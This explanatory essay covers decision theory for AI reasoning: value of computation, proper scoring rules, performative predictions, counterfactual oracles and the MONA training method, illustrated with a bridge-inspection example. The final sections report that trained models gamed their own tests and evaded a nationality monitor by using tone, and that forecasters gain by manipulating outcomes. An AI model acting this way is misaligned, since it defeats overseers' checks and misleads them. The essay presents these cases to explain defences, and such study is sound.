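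### The value of a computation

Real thinking is never free, so Good's theorem on its own cannot tell anyone when to stop. The computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald worked out a rule in their 1991 book *Do the Right Thing*. They treated each step of thought as an action with a price. Oh and Gobet (2025), in *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)*, define the resulting quantity, the value of computation, as the expected improvement in a decision minus the cost of deliberating. If $a_0$ is the action that looks best now and $a_c$ is the one that will look best after the computation $c$, then

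$$\text{VOC}(c) = \mathbb{E}\big[U(a_c) - U(a_0)\big] - \text{cost}(c)$$

The agent must value both actions by the estimates it will have after the computation. Otherwise thinking could never seem worthwhile, because $a_0$ is by definition the best action according to its current estimates. This gives a stopping rule in which the agent keeps carrying out the computation with the highest value until no computation has a positive value, and then acts.

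Computing is pointless when the time it takes outweighs the gain or when the result cannot change the decision, as Liu (1999) summarises in *Rational Metareasoning, Chapter 3*. Both situations can arise in the bridge example if the city considers reviewing the records a second time.

After a first report of "sound", the chance of a crack is 0.012 and the expected cost is 3.66. This example assumes that the second pass is also right 90% of the time and that its mistakes are independent of the first one's. If it also reports "sound", the bridge stays open with even less risk. If it reports "cracked", the two reports cancel out, the chance of a crack returns to 0.1, and the city closes the bridge. The second pass lowers the expected cost to 2.56, so it is worth about 1.1, a twelfth of what the first was worth.

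After a "cracked" report, a second pass is worth nothing to the decision, though it would make the city's belief more accurate. The chance of a crack is 0.5 after the first report. A second "cracked" report would raise it to 0.9, and a "sound" report would bring it back to 0.1, but the city would close the bridge in either case.

The city should close the bridge whenever the chance of a crack is above 1 in 15. A single pass that is 90% reliable can change the city's decision only if the chance starts between about 0.8% and 39%. Outside that range, paying for one more pass would waste money, even at a low price.

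The estimate should also include the loss from delay. If the city keeps the bridge shut while it waits, and each day of closure loses 0.5, then a second pass worth 1.1 is worthwhile only if it finishes in just over two days, even if the computing is free. A second pass is also worth less when it isn't independent of the first. If a technician has swapped two sensor labels, a second run over the same files will probably repeat the first run's mistake, so agreement between the two would be little evidence that the result is right.

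Looking only one step ahead can also make the rule stop too soon. Oh and Gobet note that the value of a computation depends partly on the later computations it makes possible. A second pass after "cracked" is worth nothing by itself, but half the time it will come back "sound" and return the chance of a crack to 0.1, where the city started and where one more pass is worth 13.4. The option of running up to two more passes is therefore worth 0.5 × 13.4 = 6.7 before costs, even though the first of them cannot change the decision. Allowing up to two more passes after "sound" also raises the value of the second pass there from 1.1 to about 2.6. A city that applied the one-step rule would stop after "cracked" and close a bridge that further passes might have kept open.

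Developers have turned the formula into a training reward. Oh and Gobet describe a 2024 method by De Sabbata and colleagues in which the reward for a chain of thought is the amount it raises the log-probability of the correct answer, minus a penalty for each token. A chain that raises the probability from 0.5 to 0.9 receives ln(0.9/0.5), or about 0.59, before the penalty. This reward keeps the form of Russell and Wefald's formula but measures improvement in the answer instead of the decision. Because it measures epistemic value, it can reward a second review of a bridge that the city will close anyway.

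### How reward can select for thinking

A system can behave roughly as if it had calculated the value of a computation, even if nobody calculated it. Hanna and Corrado showed with their corridor example that reinforcement learning can lead an agent to think when thinking helps and to stop when it no longer does. Their proofs show where the value of thinking comes from.

A thought MDP extends the Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model of reinforcement learning. An MDP consists of the states the world can be in, the available actions, the probability that each action leads to each new state, the rewards, and a factor $\gamma$ that discounts delayed rewards. A thought MDP adds a set of thought states, which are conditions the agent itself can be in, and a set of thoughts that move the agent from one thought state to another. At each step the agent either acts or thinks. An action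 can change the world state and bring a reward but leaves the thought state unchanged, while a thought changes only the thought state and brings no reward. The agent's policy depends on both the world state $s$ and the thought state $\tau$, and $v(s,\tau)$ is the total discounted reward the agent can expect from those states.

Hanna and Corrado's Proposition 4 states that an optimal policy never thinks. To prove it, suppose that an optimal policy did think in some situation. It would have to act eventually, because thinking forever earns nothing and, by assumption, the agent can always reach some reward. If it acts after $k$ thoughts, and its prospects at that point are worth $V$, then they are worth only $\gamma^k V$ at the start. But the thoughts have not changed the world, so the agent could have taken the same action immediately, continued in the same way and got the whole of $V$. The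 policy was therefore not optimal. Like the ideal reasoner, an agent with an optimal policy gains nothing from more thinking.

Theorem 5 covers agents that are not yet optimal. It concerns policy iteration, a procedure that works out the value of the current policy everywhere and then, in each situation, switches to whichever next step looks best on the assumption that the agent will follow the old policy afterwards. The two kinds of step have these values, where $s'$ is the next state of the world and $\tau'$ is the thought state that the thought leads to:

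$$\text{act: } r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[v(s',\tau)] \qquad\qquad \text{think: } \gamma\,v(s,\tau')$$

Suppose the agent used to act in this situation and the procedure now replaces that action with a thought. Then $\gamma\,v(s,\tau')$ must be greater than the value of every available action, including the old one, which was worth exactly $v(s,\tau)$. Since $\gamma$ is less than 1, $v(s,\tau')$ must exceed $v(s,\tau)$ by even more. So training selects a thought only if the agent's existing policy does better from the state that the thought leads to.

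The proof gives a slightly stronger result, that the new thought state must be more than $1/\gamma$ times as valuable as the old one, or about 11% better when $\gamma$ is 0.9. In Russell and Wefald's framework, the improvement is $v(s,\tau')-v(s,\tau)$, the value lost to delay is $(1-\gamma)\,v(s,\tau')$, and the agent thinks when the improvement exceeds the loss.

The agent must already contain the better policy. In the ten-position corridor, the agent starts in a thought state where its prospects are worth 0, because it walks away from the goal. If reaching the goal gives a reward of 1, an agent five steps away in the other thought state has prospects worth 0.9⁴, or about 0.66. A thought that takes it there is worth 0.9 × 0.66, or about 0.59. A single step towards the goal is worth nothing, because the old policy would then turn the agent round. So after one round of improvement, the agent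 thinks first unless it is right next to the goal, where one step collects the reward at once.

From then on, the agent stops needing to think at about one more position each round, working outwards from the goal, until it no longer needs to think anywhere. In the second round, walking straight to the goal from two steps away is worth 0.9, because the old policy now reaches the goal from the next position. Thinking first is worth 0.81. Further back, walking one step and then thinking is worth exactly as much as thinking and then walking, so the agent has no reason to change yet.

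To test whether language models meet the theorem's condition, Hanna and Corrado gave eleven of them sums of five four-digit numbers. In one version the prompt ended at the equals sign, and in the other it also included the partial sums. With the partial sums, accuracy rose from 5% to 96% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and from 0.3% to 28.5% for Tulu-2-7b, the model that scored lowest with them. These models could clearly do better from a better thought state. But the researchers wrote the correct partial sums themselves, so the test does not show how often a model would reach that state on its own.

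They also trained a small simulated agent on a grid to go to one of two opposite corners, depending on a signal the agent could also produce itself. They then rewarded it for visiting both corners in order. The agent learned to give itself the first signal, walk to the first corner, give itself the second signal and walk to the other corner. It learned much faster than a similar agent that could not produce the signals. Agents without the earlier training learned nothing, whether or not they could signal to themselves. Thinking helped by calling up skills the agent already had, as the theorem predicts.

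Two of Hanna and Corrado's assumptions would not hold for the bridge decision. One is that rewards are never negative. When rewards can be negative, an agent can gain by stalling. Each of the city's options costs something or, at best, nothing, so a developer who used those costs as rewards would be training the system on rewards that are negative or zero. With a discount factor of 0.9, a closure that costs 20 today counts as 18 after one step of thought and as about 2.4 after twenty. A system trained this way could improve its score by never deciding. The developer would have to penalize delay or reward the system for reaching a decision.

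The other assumption is that the world does not change while the agent thinks. This is reasonable for a board game or a mathematics problem but not for a cracked girder that carries lorries all day. Hanna and Corrado acknowledge the problem and leave it for later work, but they do suggest adjusting the discount for the speed of thought. If a thought takes a hundredth of the time of an action, its discount should be $\gamma^{1/100}$, about 0.999 when $\gamma$ is 0.9. A thought then needs to improve the agent's prospects by only about 0.1% to be worth having, so a fast thinker should think more than a slow one about the same bridge.

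### Deciding how long to decide

Estimating the value of a computation is itself a computation. If the city should think about the bridge only when the thinking is worth the effort, then presumably it should estimate that worth only when the estimate is worth the effort, and so on without end. The economist John Conlisk made this point in a 1996 survey of research on limited rationality. Including the effort of thinking in a decision creates a new and usually harder decision, which also takes effort to think through.

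Skyrms reaches a similar problem from Good's theorem. If free information were always available and the city could always put off its decision, accepting every offer would mean never doing anything about the bridge. The theorem does not recommend this, because it compares deciding now with learning something and then deciding, and a city that always waits never decides. Skyrms concludes that people should compare whole strategies for deliberating, including the chance that a strategy never produces a decision. One simple safeguard is a time limit with a default action.

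This comparison is easy for the bridge. Suppose each pass costs 1. Closing the bridge without any analysis costs 20. Buying one pass and acting on it costs 7.6 on average. A third strategy is to buy one pass, leave the bridge open if the result is "sound", and otherwise buy up to two more passes to see whether they overturn that result. This strategy costs about 6.7. The city can pick the cheapest of the three without first working out how long to spend comparing them.

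This only partly answers the objection, because there are countless strategies the city has not considered, and choosing which ones to compare also takes thought. In 1991 the economist Barton Lipman offered a more ambitious reply, a model of a person who is unsure how to decide, unsure how to decide how to decide, and so on. He found conditions under which this sequence converges, so that a single decision problem can represent all the levels at once. His result shows that the idea of an optimal choice by a limited thinker is coherent, but it does not give such a thinker a way to find that choice with little effort.

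Training offers a more practical solution, because a system can learn a habit of when to stop thinking instead of calculating it each time. The agent in the corridor, for example, never estimates the value of a thought. In *MetaCtrl*, Wen, Han and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to control how long a large one reasons. At paragraph breaks, this controller reads the chain of thought so far and instructs the reasoning model to continue, be more concise, skip ahead, or stop and answer. The controller's reward is highest for short chains of thought that end in a correct answer. A wrong answer earns the same penalty at any length, so cutting off a hard problem early doesn't reduce the penalty. With a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model (parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model), the controller raised average accuracy by 4.7 percentage points and cut output length by 53%. With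 a 32-billion-parameter model, it cut output length by 46%, while average accuracy on four mathematics and science tests stayed about the same, at 62.1% against 62.3%.

The regress has not quite gone away here. Wen and colleagues count only the reasoning model's tokens, both in the reward and in the reported savings. They leave out the work of the 4-billion-parameter controller, which has to read the text at every pause. They also fixed the points at which the controller steps in, rather than training another model to decide when to consult it. Most regresses of this kind end this way in practice.

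A buyer can also set an upper limit on the total value of further analysis, including the time spent deciding whether to do it. Once the city has paid for the first analysis, its expected cost is 6.6, and even perfect knowledge of the girder could only reduce that to 2. All the analysis and deliberation that follows, such as another pass over the records or a meeting about whether to commission one, is therefore worth at most 4.6 on average, or $460,000.

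## Scoring conclusions by their accuracy

The $460,000 limit on the value of further analysis depends on what the city would do with the results. A city choosing between two suppliers' systems may instead want to know how accurately each one judges bridges. It can compare each system's judgments with what engineers find under the paint, regardless of what it then does about the bridges.

The simplest score is the share of verdicts that turn out to be correct. But this gives a system that was 51% sure of a crack as much credit as one that was 99% sure. Asking for a probability and measuring how far it was from the truth is more informative.

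### The Brier score

The meteorologist Glenn Brier published the best-known measure in 1950. It counts a crack as 1 and no crack as 0. The loss is the squared distance between that number and the reported probability $p$, so it is $(1-p)^2$ if there is a crack and $p^2$ if there isn't, and lower is better. A report of 0.9 loses 0.01 on a cracked girder and 0.81 on a sound one, while a report of 0.5 always loses 0.25. Konek and Levinstein's *The Foundations of Epistemic Decision Theory* defines the score for a set of claims as the average of these squared distances.

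The squaring matters because the plain distance would reward exaggeration. Suppose a system believes the chance of a crack is 0.7. If it reports 0.7, its expected distance from the truth is 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42. If it reports 1, the expected distance is only 0.3, so the system scores better by claiming a certainty it doesn't have.

With squared distances, honesty is the best policy. If the system believes that the chance of a crack is $q$ and reports $p$, its expected loss is

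$$q(1-p)^2+(1-q)p^2 \;=\; p^2-2pq+q \;=\; (p-q)^2+q(1-q)$$

The system's report has no effect on $q(1-q)$. The other term, $(p-q)^2$, is zero if the system reports what it believes and positive if it reports anything else. For example, a system that assigns a claim a probability of 0.5 but reports 0.9 raises its expected loss from 0.25 to 0.41.

A scoring rule is proper if reporting one's true belief gives the best expected score when the report does not affect the outcome. It is strictly proper if every other report gives a worse expected score, as with the Brier score. Rewarding accuracy raises a separate problem when forecasts do affect outcomes, which Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues study in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*.

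A Brier score means little without a baseline. If one bridge in ten has a crack, a system can get an average loss of 0.09 by reporting 0.1 for every bridge, without opening any files. This low loss shows no knowledge of any particular bridge. The city's system, which is right 90% of the time, has an expected loss of about 0.055 after one pass over the records, 39% less than the baseline.

### The logarithmic score

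There are infinitely many strictly proper rules. A theorem that Tilmann Gneiting and Adrian Raftery published in 2007, and that Oesterheld and colleagues use, describes them all. For a yes-or-no question, any curve over the probabilities from 0 to 1 that bends upwards throughout gives such a rule. A straight line touches the curve at the probability the forecaster reports, and the line's height at the probability the forecaster believes is their expected score. Because the curve bends upwards, the line is below it everywhere except where they touch, so the expected score is highest when the forecaster reports the probability they believe.

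The main alternative to the Brier score is the logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to whatever happened. Written as a loss, it is $-\ln p$ if there is a crack and $-\ln(1-p)$ if there isn't. As Oesterheld and colleagues note, developers use this loss to train large language models. A model that gave the next token in its training text a probability of 0.5 has a loss of about 0.69, and one that gave it 0.01 has a loss of about 4.6. This rewards honest probabilities about what a text will contain, which may differ from what is true. If most inspection reports in the training text wrongly described a girder as sound, the model would score well by giving the word "sound" a high probability.

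The logarithmic score penalizes extreme false confidence much more heavily than the Brier score does. Suppose a girder has a crack, to which one system gave a probability of 0.01 and another 0.0001. Their Brier losses are almost the same, at 0.98 and 0.9998, but their logarithmic losses are 4.6 and 9.2. A system that gave the crack a probability of zero has an infinite logarithmic loss, and its average stays infinite however good its other forecasts are. A buyer might want that severity where a single confident mistake can kill people. It is less convenient for comparing suppliers on a few dozen bridges, because one answer can decide the result.

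The logarithmic and Brier scores can also disagree when there are more than two possibilities. Suppose the odd readings could come from a crack, a loose sensor or a stuck bearing. One system assigns these causes probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and another assigns 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. If the cause is a crack, the systems tie on the logarithmic score, which depends only on the probability assigned to the actual cause. The Brier loss, summed over the three possibilities, is 0.5 for the first system and 0.375 for the second, which is lower because the second system split the remaining probability evenly between the other two causes.

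According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms*, philosophers who measure the accuracy of beliefs now most commonly assume strictly proper scoring rules. Two of the sets of conditions the supplement describes single out the Brier score. For most buyers, choosing a strictly proper rule matters more than choosing between these two sets of conditions.

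### When accuracy and usefulness come apart

After a first report of "cracked" puts the chance of a crack at 0.5, a second pass on its own has no value for the city's decision, because the city closes the bridge whatever the result, but it makes the conclusion much more accurate in expectation. An honest report of 0.5 has an expected Brier loss of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The second pass is equally likely to raise the probability to 0.9 or lower it to 0.1, and either way the expected loss is then 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. The second pass therefore removes nearly two thirds of the expected inaccuracy.

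After a first report of "sound", the results are almost the reverse:

| First report | Chance of a crack | Expected Brier loss before second pass | Expected Brier loss after it | Value of second pass to the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Cracked" | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.09 | $0 |
| "Sound" | 0.012 | 0.0120 | 0.0111 | $110,000 |

The pass worth $110,000 improves expected accuracy by less than 0.001, about 1/170 of the improvement from the pass worth nothing. The result is similar under the logarithmic score. A city that could afford only one pass and chose by the gain in accuracy would buy the one worth nothing.

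The city's costs act as a proper scoring rule. The city closes the bridge whenever the reported chance of a crack is above 1 in 15, so a system scored on those costs can do no better than report its actual probability. But the rule is not strictly proper, because a system that assigns a crack a probability of 0.5 does equally well by reporting 0.1 or 0.99. A strictly proper score is sensitive to every difference in probability, including the many that don't affect this decision. It is useful when the city doesn't yet know what it will use the answer for, or when it wants evidence about how the system will do on other bridges, but it is a poor guide to how much analysis this bridge needs.

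### Trading one false belief for many accurate ones

Veritists think accuracy is the only thing that makes a belief epistemically good. If they are right, it may sometimes be epistemically better to believe something plainly false. Hilary Greaves gave the best-known example in 2013, and Konek and Levinstein work through it in detail.

Emily is walking through the Garden of Epistemic Imps, where a child is playing on the grass in front of her. Ten more children are in a summerhouse nearby, and they can read her mind. If Emily's degree of belief that there is a child in front of her is $x$, each of the ten will come out to play with probability $1-0.5x$. Each will therefore come out with probability 0.5 if she is certain that the child is there, while all ten will come out if she is certain, despite what she sees, that there is no child there.

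Suppose Emily gives the visible child a probability $y$ and judges the chances of the other ten correctly. Adding up the Brier losses on all eleven beliefs gives an expected total of

$$(1-y)^2+10\times\frac{y}{2}\left(1-\frac{y}{2}\right)=1+3y-1.5y^2$$

If Emily is honest, $y$ is 1 and the total is 2.5, because she loses nothing on the child she can see and 0.25 on each of the other ten. If she denies that the visible child exists, $y$ is 0 and the total is only 1, because she is entirely wrong about that child but entirely right about the other ten. The false belief gives a lower total than honesty whenever there are more than four children in the summerhouse.

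The logarithmic score does not solve the problem. Assigning zero probability to the child she can see would now bring Emily an infinite loss, but she would do best by assigning only about 6%. Her expected total loss would then be about 4.2, compared with 6.9 if she were honest. Konek and Levinstein note that there is a similar case for any measure of accuracy.

They reply that Greaves's argument confuses a belief with the act of adopting it. In an example they borrow from Elizabeth Anscombe, a man shops from a list while a detective writes down what he buys. If butter is on the list and the man buys margarine, the mistake is in what he did, but if the detective then writes "butter", that mistake is in the record. Actions are good if they change the world in the right way, but beliefs, like the detective's record, are good if they fit the world. If accuracy is all Emily wants, adopting the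 false belief would get her more of it. But once she had adopted it, she would estimate that a state of mind that included belief in the visible child was more accurate than her own. On this view she would be irrational to hold the false belief, even though adopting it would make her more accurate overall.

Richard Pettigrew thinks this reply fails and that the common intuition about such bribes is mistaken. Even if Konek and Levinstein are right about rational belief, their distinction does little to protect a developer. If training rewards the total accuracy of many answers, and one false answer can make the others more accurate, training will favour the false answer.

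In *Epistemic Teleology and the Separateness of Propositions*, Berker (2013) objects to all trade-offs of this kind. He discusses an atheist scientist who wants a grant for research that would lead to many important true beliefs. The grant comes from a religious organisation that funds only believers, and the scientist is such a bad liar that only sincere belief in God would secure it. Few people would say that the benefits of the research justify that belief, but a theory on which people should maximise true belief seems to imply that they do. Critics of utilitarianism complain that it sacrifices one person for the benefit of others and so ignores the separateness of persons. Berker thinks that epistemology must likewise respect the separateness of propositions, so that whether a belief is justified does not depend on what it does for the truth of beliefs about other matters.

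One way to avoid the scientist's conclusion is to ignore a belief's later effects, as Isaac Levi did. Berker asks why someone who wants to promote true belief should ignore them, except to escape the objection. Another way is to count only the beliefs a person holds now, which excludes the scientist's future discoveries. But this does not help with the imps, since Emily holds all eleven of her beliefs at once. Counting only important truths does not help with the scientist either, because the discoveries would be important.

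Defenders of epistemic consequentialism have answered mainly on behalf of reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. In *A Defence of Epistemic Consequentialism*, Ahlstrom-Vij and Dunn argue that Berker's cases do not refute reliabilism, because most reliabilists judge a process by the beliefs it produces directly. Believing whatever wins a grant is a bad way to find out whether God exists, and the later discoveries don't count in its favour because they would come from laboratory work. In *Why no true Reliabilist should endorse Reliabilism* (2023), they argue that reliabilism itself limits how people may form beliefs, whatever truths might follow. This is a good defence of reliabilism, but it gives up the idea that a person should believe whatever leads to the greatest total accuracy.

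The city can follow Berker's view without settling the philosophical dispute if it scores the verdict on each bridge against that bridge alone. It can safely add up the scores afterwards as long as no verdict affects the evidence or the outcome for another bridge, because answering every question honestly then gives the best total.

### What accuracy leaves out

A belief can have good qualities besides accuracy. Konek and Levinstein begin by listing some, such as being specific and informative, explaining different phenomena in a simple and unified way, and fitting the evidence. Berker's scientist also cared which truths the research would reach. An accuracy score measures none of this directly, although a buyer can account for some of it by choosing the questions well.

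The importance of a question is the easiest factor to include. The city can decide beforehand that a motorway bridge counts ten times as much as a footbridge and multiply the losses accordingly. The score remains proper, because multiplying every possible loss on a question by the same number doesn't change which report is best.

A missed crack costs the city fifteen times as much as a closure, but the city does better to account for this when it decides whether to close the bridge than to build it into the score. If the score multiplies errors on cracked girders by fifteen, a system that estimates the chance of a crack at 0.1 gets its best expected score by reporting 0.625. The city would then have to work backwards to recover the system's actual estimate.

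How informative the conclusions are also depends on the question. A system that may choose its own claims can score perfectly by making only trivial ones. If the city instead asks for the probability of a crack in each of eight girders, a vague suspicion about the whole bridge will score worse than a correct report about the north girder. The city should also fix the list of bridges before the work begins. Otherwise, a supplier could skip the hard ones and get a better average than a more capable rival that attempts them all.

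Accuracy scores don't easily capture how well a system explains its conclusions. Even if a system has judged many bridges very accurately, the engineers can't learn from that record why the north girder cracked. To assess the explanation, someone has to grade the reasoning as well as the answer.

### Finding answers to score against

All these methods need a correct answer, which for forecasts becomes available with time. The forecasting platform Metaculus runs tournaments in which AI systems and people estimate the chances of future events. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professional forecasters scored an average of 0.26 points per question higher than a team of the ten best bots, on a scale where 0 means that the teams did equally well. If there were no real difference between the teams, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about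 93.5% of the time. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by about 20 points.

The best people still did better than any single bot. When Wilson ranked everyone individually, professionals took the top four places and six of the top ten, down from nine the season before. More bots did not make a better team, and a combined team of all 274 scored about 12 points below the professionals. The tournament is good evidence about accuracy on questions that events soon settle, but weaker evidence about questions such as why a girder cracked, which may never get a clear answer.

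When checking every answer would cost too much, a buyer can check a random sample. If the engineers strip the paint from one bridge in twenty, chosen at random, a false report raises a system's expected loss by a twentieth of what it would under full inspection, so honest reports still minimize that loss. This works only if the choice of bridges doesn't depend on the reports. If the engineers inspect and score only the bridges that a system labels cracked, the system can avoid any loss by labeling every bridge sound.

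A program can't always score a mathematical proof by comparing it with a known one, because a correct proof may look completely different. For its *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026), the First Proof Project collected research problems that mathematicians had solved but not published, and gave five AI systems one attempt at each of ten problems. About thirty expert referees reviewed the results without knowing which system had written them. They scored correctness, exposition and attribution (proper credit to earlier work) separately, so good writing could not offset a false proof. With separate scores, a buyer who only needs to know whether a theorem holds can ignore exposition, and one who wants to understand the proof can give it as much weight as correctness.

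## Rewarding true answers without rewarding influence

Accuracy scores work well for judging whether a proof is valid or a girder is cracked, because the judgment doesn't change the answer. Forecasts about people are different, because people read them and react. A prediction is performative if making it changes the chance of the event it predicts. Rewarding accuracy on performative predictions also rewards influence, because a system can improve its score by making events easier to predict.

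### A forecast that causes a bank run

Suppose a regulator publishes an AI system's forecast $p$ of the chance that depositors will rush to empty their accounts at a bank. Some depositors see the forecast and withdraw their money, so the chance of a run becomes $q = 0.3 + 0.5p$. An honest forecast has to be right after people have read it, so it must satisfy $p = 0.3 + 0.5p$, which gives $p = 0.6$. Researchers call such a self-consistent forecast a fixed point.

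The expected Brier loss again combines misreporting with uncertainty:

$$(p-q)^2+q(1-q)=0.30-0.10p$$

The loss falls steadily as the forecast rises, so the system does best by declaring a run certain.

| Forecast | Chance of a run | Loss from misreporting | Loss from uncertainty | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |

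Over a hundred banks like this one, the forecasts with the best score would cause about twenty more runs than honest forecasts.

The Brier score rewards the system for bringing about whichever outcome is easier to make predictable, which need not be a run. If the chance of a run were $0.2 + 0.5p$, the honest forecast would be 0.4, but the system would score best by forecasting 0, which would calm depositors and halve the chance of a run to 0.2. The regulator would welcome this influence, but only because the outcome that was easier to make predictable happened to be the one it wanted.

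The logarithmic score doesn't remove the incentive either. In the original example, a system scored this way would do best by forecasting about 0.82, which would raise the chance of a run to 0.71.

### Why changing the scoring rule is not enough

Oesterheld and colleagues proved that every strictly proper scoring rule has this weakness. For any such rule and any forecast short of certainty, they can construct a case in which that forecast is the only honest one but another has a better expected score. They also proved that if the relation between forecasts and outcomes varies smoothly and at random, an honest forecast short of certainty almost never has the best expected score.

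In the bank example, raising the forecast from 0.60 to 0.61 adds only 0.000025 to the loss from misreporting, because that loss grows with the square of the error. The same change lowers the loss from uncertainty by about 0.001, roughly forty times as much. Some exaggeration therefore nearly always lowers the total loss.

The incentive to misreport depends on how strongly the forecast moves events. Oesterheld and colleagues derive a bound which implies that, for a yes-or-no question under the Brier score, the error of the best-scoring forecast is at most the strength of its influence times its distance from one half. If the bank's depositors reacted less, so that the chance of a run was $0.48 + 0.2p$, the honest forecast would still be 0.6. The best-scoring forecast would be about 0.63 and the chance of a run about 0.61, an error that a buyer might tolerate.

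For yes-or-no questions, a specially designed scoring rule can make the error as small as the buyer likes, but it has to penalize the same mistake very differently at different probabilities. To keep the bank forecast within one percentage point of the truth, the exponential rules that Oesterheld and colleagues use must penalize a small error near two thirds over 4,000 times as heavily as one near one half. A system trained this way might learn little about events with even odds. The researchers proved that every rule with this accuracy has a similar imbalance, and that no proper rule can remove the error when there are three or more possible outcomes. In simulations with five outcomes, the Brier score often produced sizeable errors.

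A developer can instead change the training procedure. The regulator publishes a forecast and records how often runs follow. The developer then retrains the system to match that record as if it were fixed, so training never rewards the system for changing the record. If the first forecast is 0.9, the chance of a run is 0.75. That becomes the next forecast, which leads to a chance of 0.675, and the sequence settles at 0.6.

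This makes forecasts honest, but they can still cause harm. In another example from Oesterheld and colleagues, a newspaper's forecast of a bank run has three fixed points, at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. Repeated retraining would end at 0.1 if it started just below 0.6, and at 0.9 if it started just above. Both final forecasts would be accurate, but the forecast of 0.9 would probably bring down the bank.

### Scoring only the answers that nobody reads

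An oracle, in AI safety research, is a system that can only answer questions. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, designed a "counterfactual oracle" that gains nothing by manipulating its readers. It works in four steps:

1. The system answers a question about something measurable, such as a company's profit next year.
2. A random process occasionally hides the answer from everyone.
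3. If the answer is hidden, an automatic checker waits for the outcome and scores the answer with a proper scoring rule.
4. Otherwise the operators give the system a reward of zero and shut it down, and only then read the answer.

The system can earn a reward only when nobody reads its answer. Its best strategy is therefore to report what it expects to happen in that case, and a manipulative answer brings no extra reward.

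But the answer describes what happens if nobody reads it, so it may be wrong for the people who do. Suppose the chance of a run is 0.4 when nobody publishes a forecast. The oracle reports 0.4, the regulator publishes it, and the chance rises to 0.5.

Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. When people could read a prediction, the company's profit was 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the prediction. A company that would have earned 6 therefore earned 7.8 after a published prediction of 6. A prediction of 10.5 would have been self-consistent, because the company would then have earned 10.5. During training, the network's error fell to zero on hidden predictions but not on published ones.

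Hiding answers also wastes some of them. If each bridge analysis costs $1.34 million, hiding one answer in a hundred would cost the city an average of $13,400 per bridge. The system would learn from only one answer in a hundred.

The checker must be able to measure the outcome without help, and the system must not be able to manipulate it. If the question is whether a medical treatment works, somebody has to give patients the treatment even when the answer is hidden. The operators also cannot hide one oracle's answer and then ask a second oracle the same question, because the first could anticipate this and predict a world in which people read the second answer.

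Armstrong and O'Rourke also describe an oracle that can only choose from a short list of answers its operators consider safe. The restriction makes elaborate manipulation harder. But people read every answer, so the oracle could still name a stock that will rise because investors hear the prediction.

### Setting forecasters against each other

*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) gives an example in which there is no honest forecast. A hospital gives extra care to patients whose predicted chance of death is above 70%. For one type of patient, the chance is 90% without extra care and 20% with it. A forecast of 90% triggers the extra care, which lowers the chance to 20%, while a forecast of 20% leaves the chance at 90%. The best-scoring forecast is exactly 70%, which is not high enough to trigger the care, so 90% of these patients die.

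The hospital could instead ask for two forecasts, one with extra care and one without, and choose the option that looks better. If the system honestly forecasts that 20% of patients would die with extra care and 90% without it, the doctors give the care, and the expected Brier loss is 0.16. If the system falsely claims that 95% would die even with extra care, the doctors withhold it. The false claim is then never tested, and the system is scored only on its honest 90% forecast, which has an expected loss of 0.09. Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can prevent this when there is one forecaster and the decision-maker always picks the best-looking option.

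Hudson proposes using at least two forecasters and scoring each by how much it beats the others. If both forecast that 90% would die without care, they tie, and neither gains from steering the doctors towards that option. If both also falsely claim that 95% would die with care, one can gain by switching to the honest forecast of 20%. The doctors follow the more favourable forecast for each option, so they would then give the care. The honest forecaster's expected loss would be 0.16 and its rival's about 0.72. This advantage of about 0.56 makes the false agreement unstable. Hudson proved that at every equilibrium of this game the decision-maker chooses the best option, and that among symmetric scoring rules only this kind of zero-sum scoring makes that possible.

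In an experiment with eight actions and eight outcomes, Hudson trained models on a score that included their effect on a simulated user's choice. With ordinary scoring, the models became more accurate about the actions the user took but less accurate overall, and the user's results stopped improving. With zero-sum scoring, accuracy and the user's results both kept rising.

The main theorem requires all the forecasters to have the same information. If one supplier knows much more about bridge repairs than its rival, it can expect to win whenever the city chooses a repair, so it gains by making repairs look attractive. Hudson leaves the case of unequal information for later work. The buyer also has to pay for several systems and describe the options in detail. If a diner asks only which restaurant to choose, for example, the forecasters can still influence which dish the diner orders.

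### Rewarding one step at a time

An agent has more ways to influence its score, because its early steps can change how someone will judge its later ones. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) propose MONA ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval"), a training method that removes the reward for this kind of influence.

Ordinary reinforcement learning credits each action with the rewards that follow it, however much later they arrive. MONA credits it only with

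$$r^I(s,a)+r^A(s,a)$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward for action $a$ in situation $s$, and $r^A$ is an overseer's judgment of how useful the action will be later. The overseer makes this judgment without seeing what the action leads to. The agent can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways that make sense to the overseer.

Farquhar and colleagues tested this on programming problems with Google's language model Gemini 1.5 Flash. The model first wrote ten tests and then a program. It earned a reward if the tests were correct, whether or not they covered the whole problem, and another if the program passed them. After about 500 steps of ordinary reinforcement learning, the model had learned to cheat. When asked for a program to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already sorted, and then a program that returned the list unchanged. The model trained with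 MONA earned less reward but did much better on tests it had not written.

In another experiment, the model summarized a loan application and then accepted or rejected it using only the summary. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality always matched the correct decision, while the applicant's income and expenses matched it only 70% of the time. A correct decision earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.4. With ordinary training, the model beat that limit with almost no penalties because it learned to hint at nationality through the tone of its summaries. It made an English applicant's finances sound worse than those of an otherwise identical Welsh applicant. With MONA, the model scored about 0.4, and changing an applicant's nationality made no difference to its decisions.

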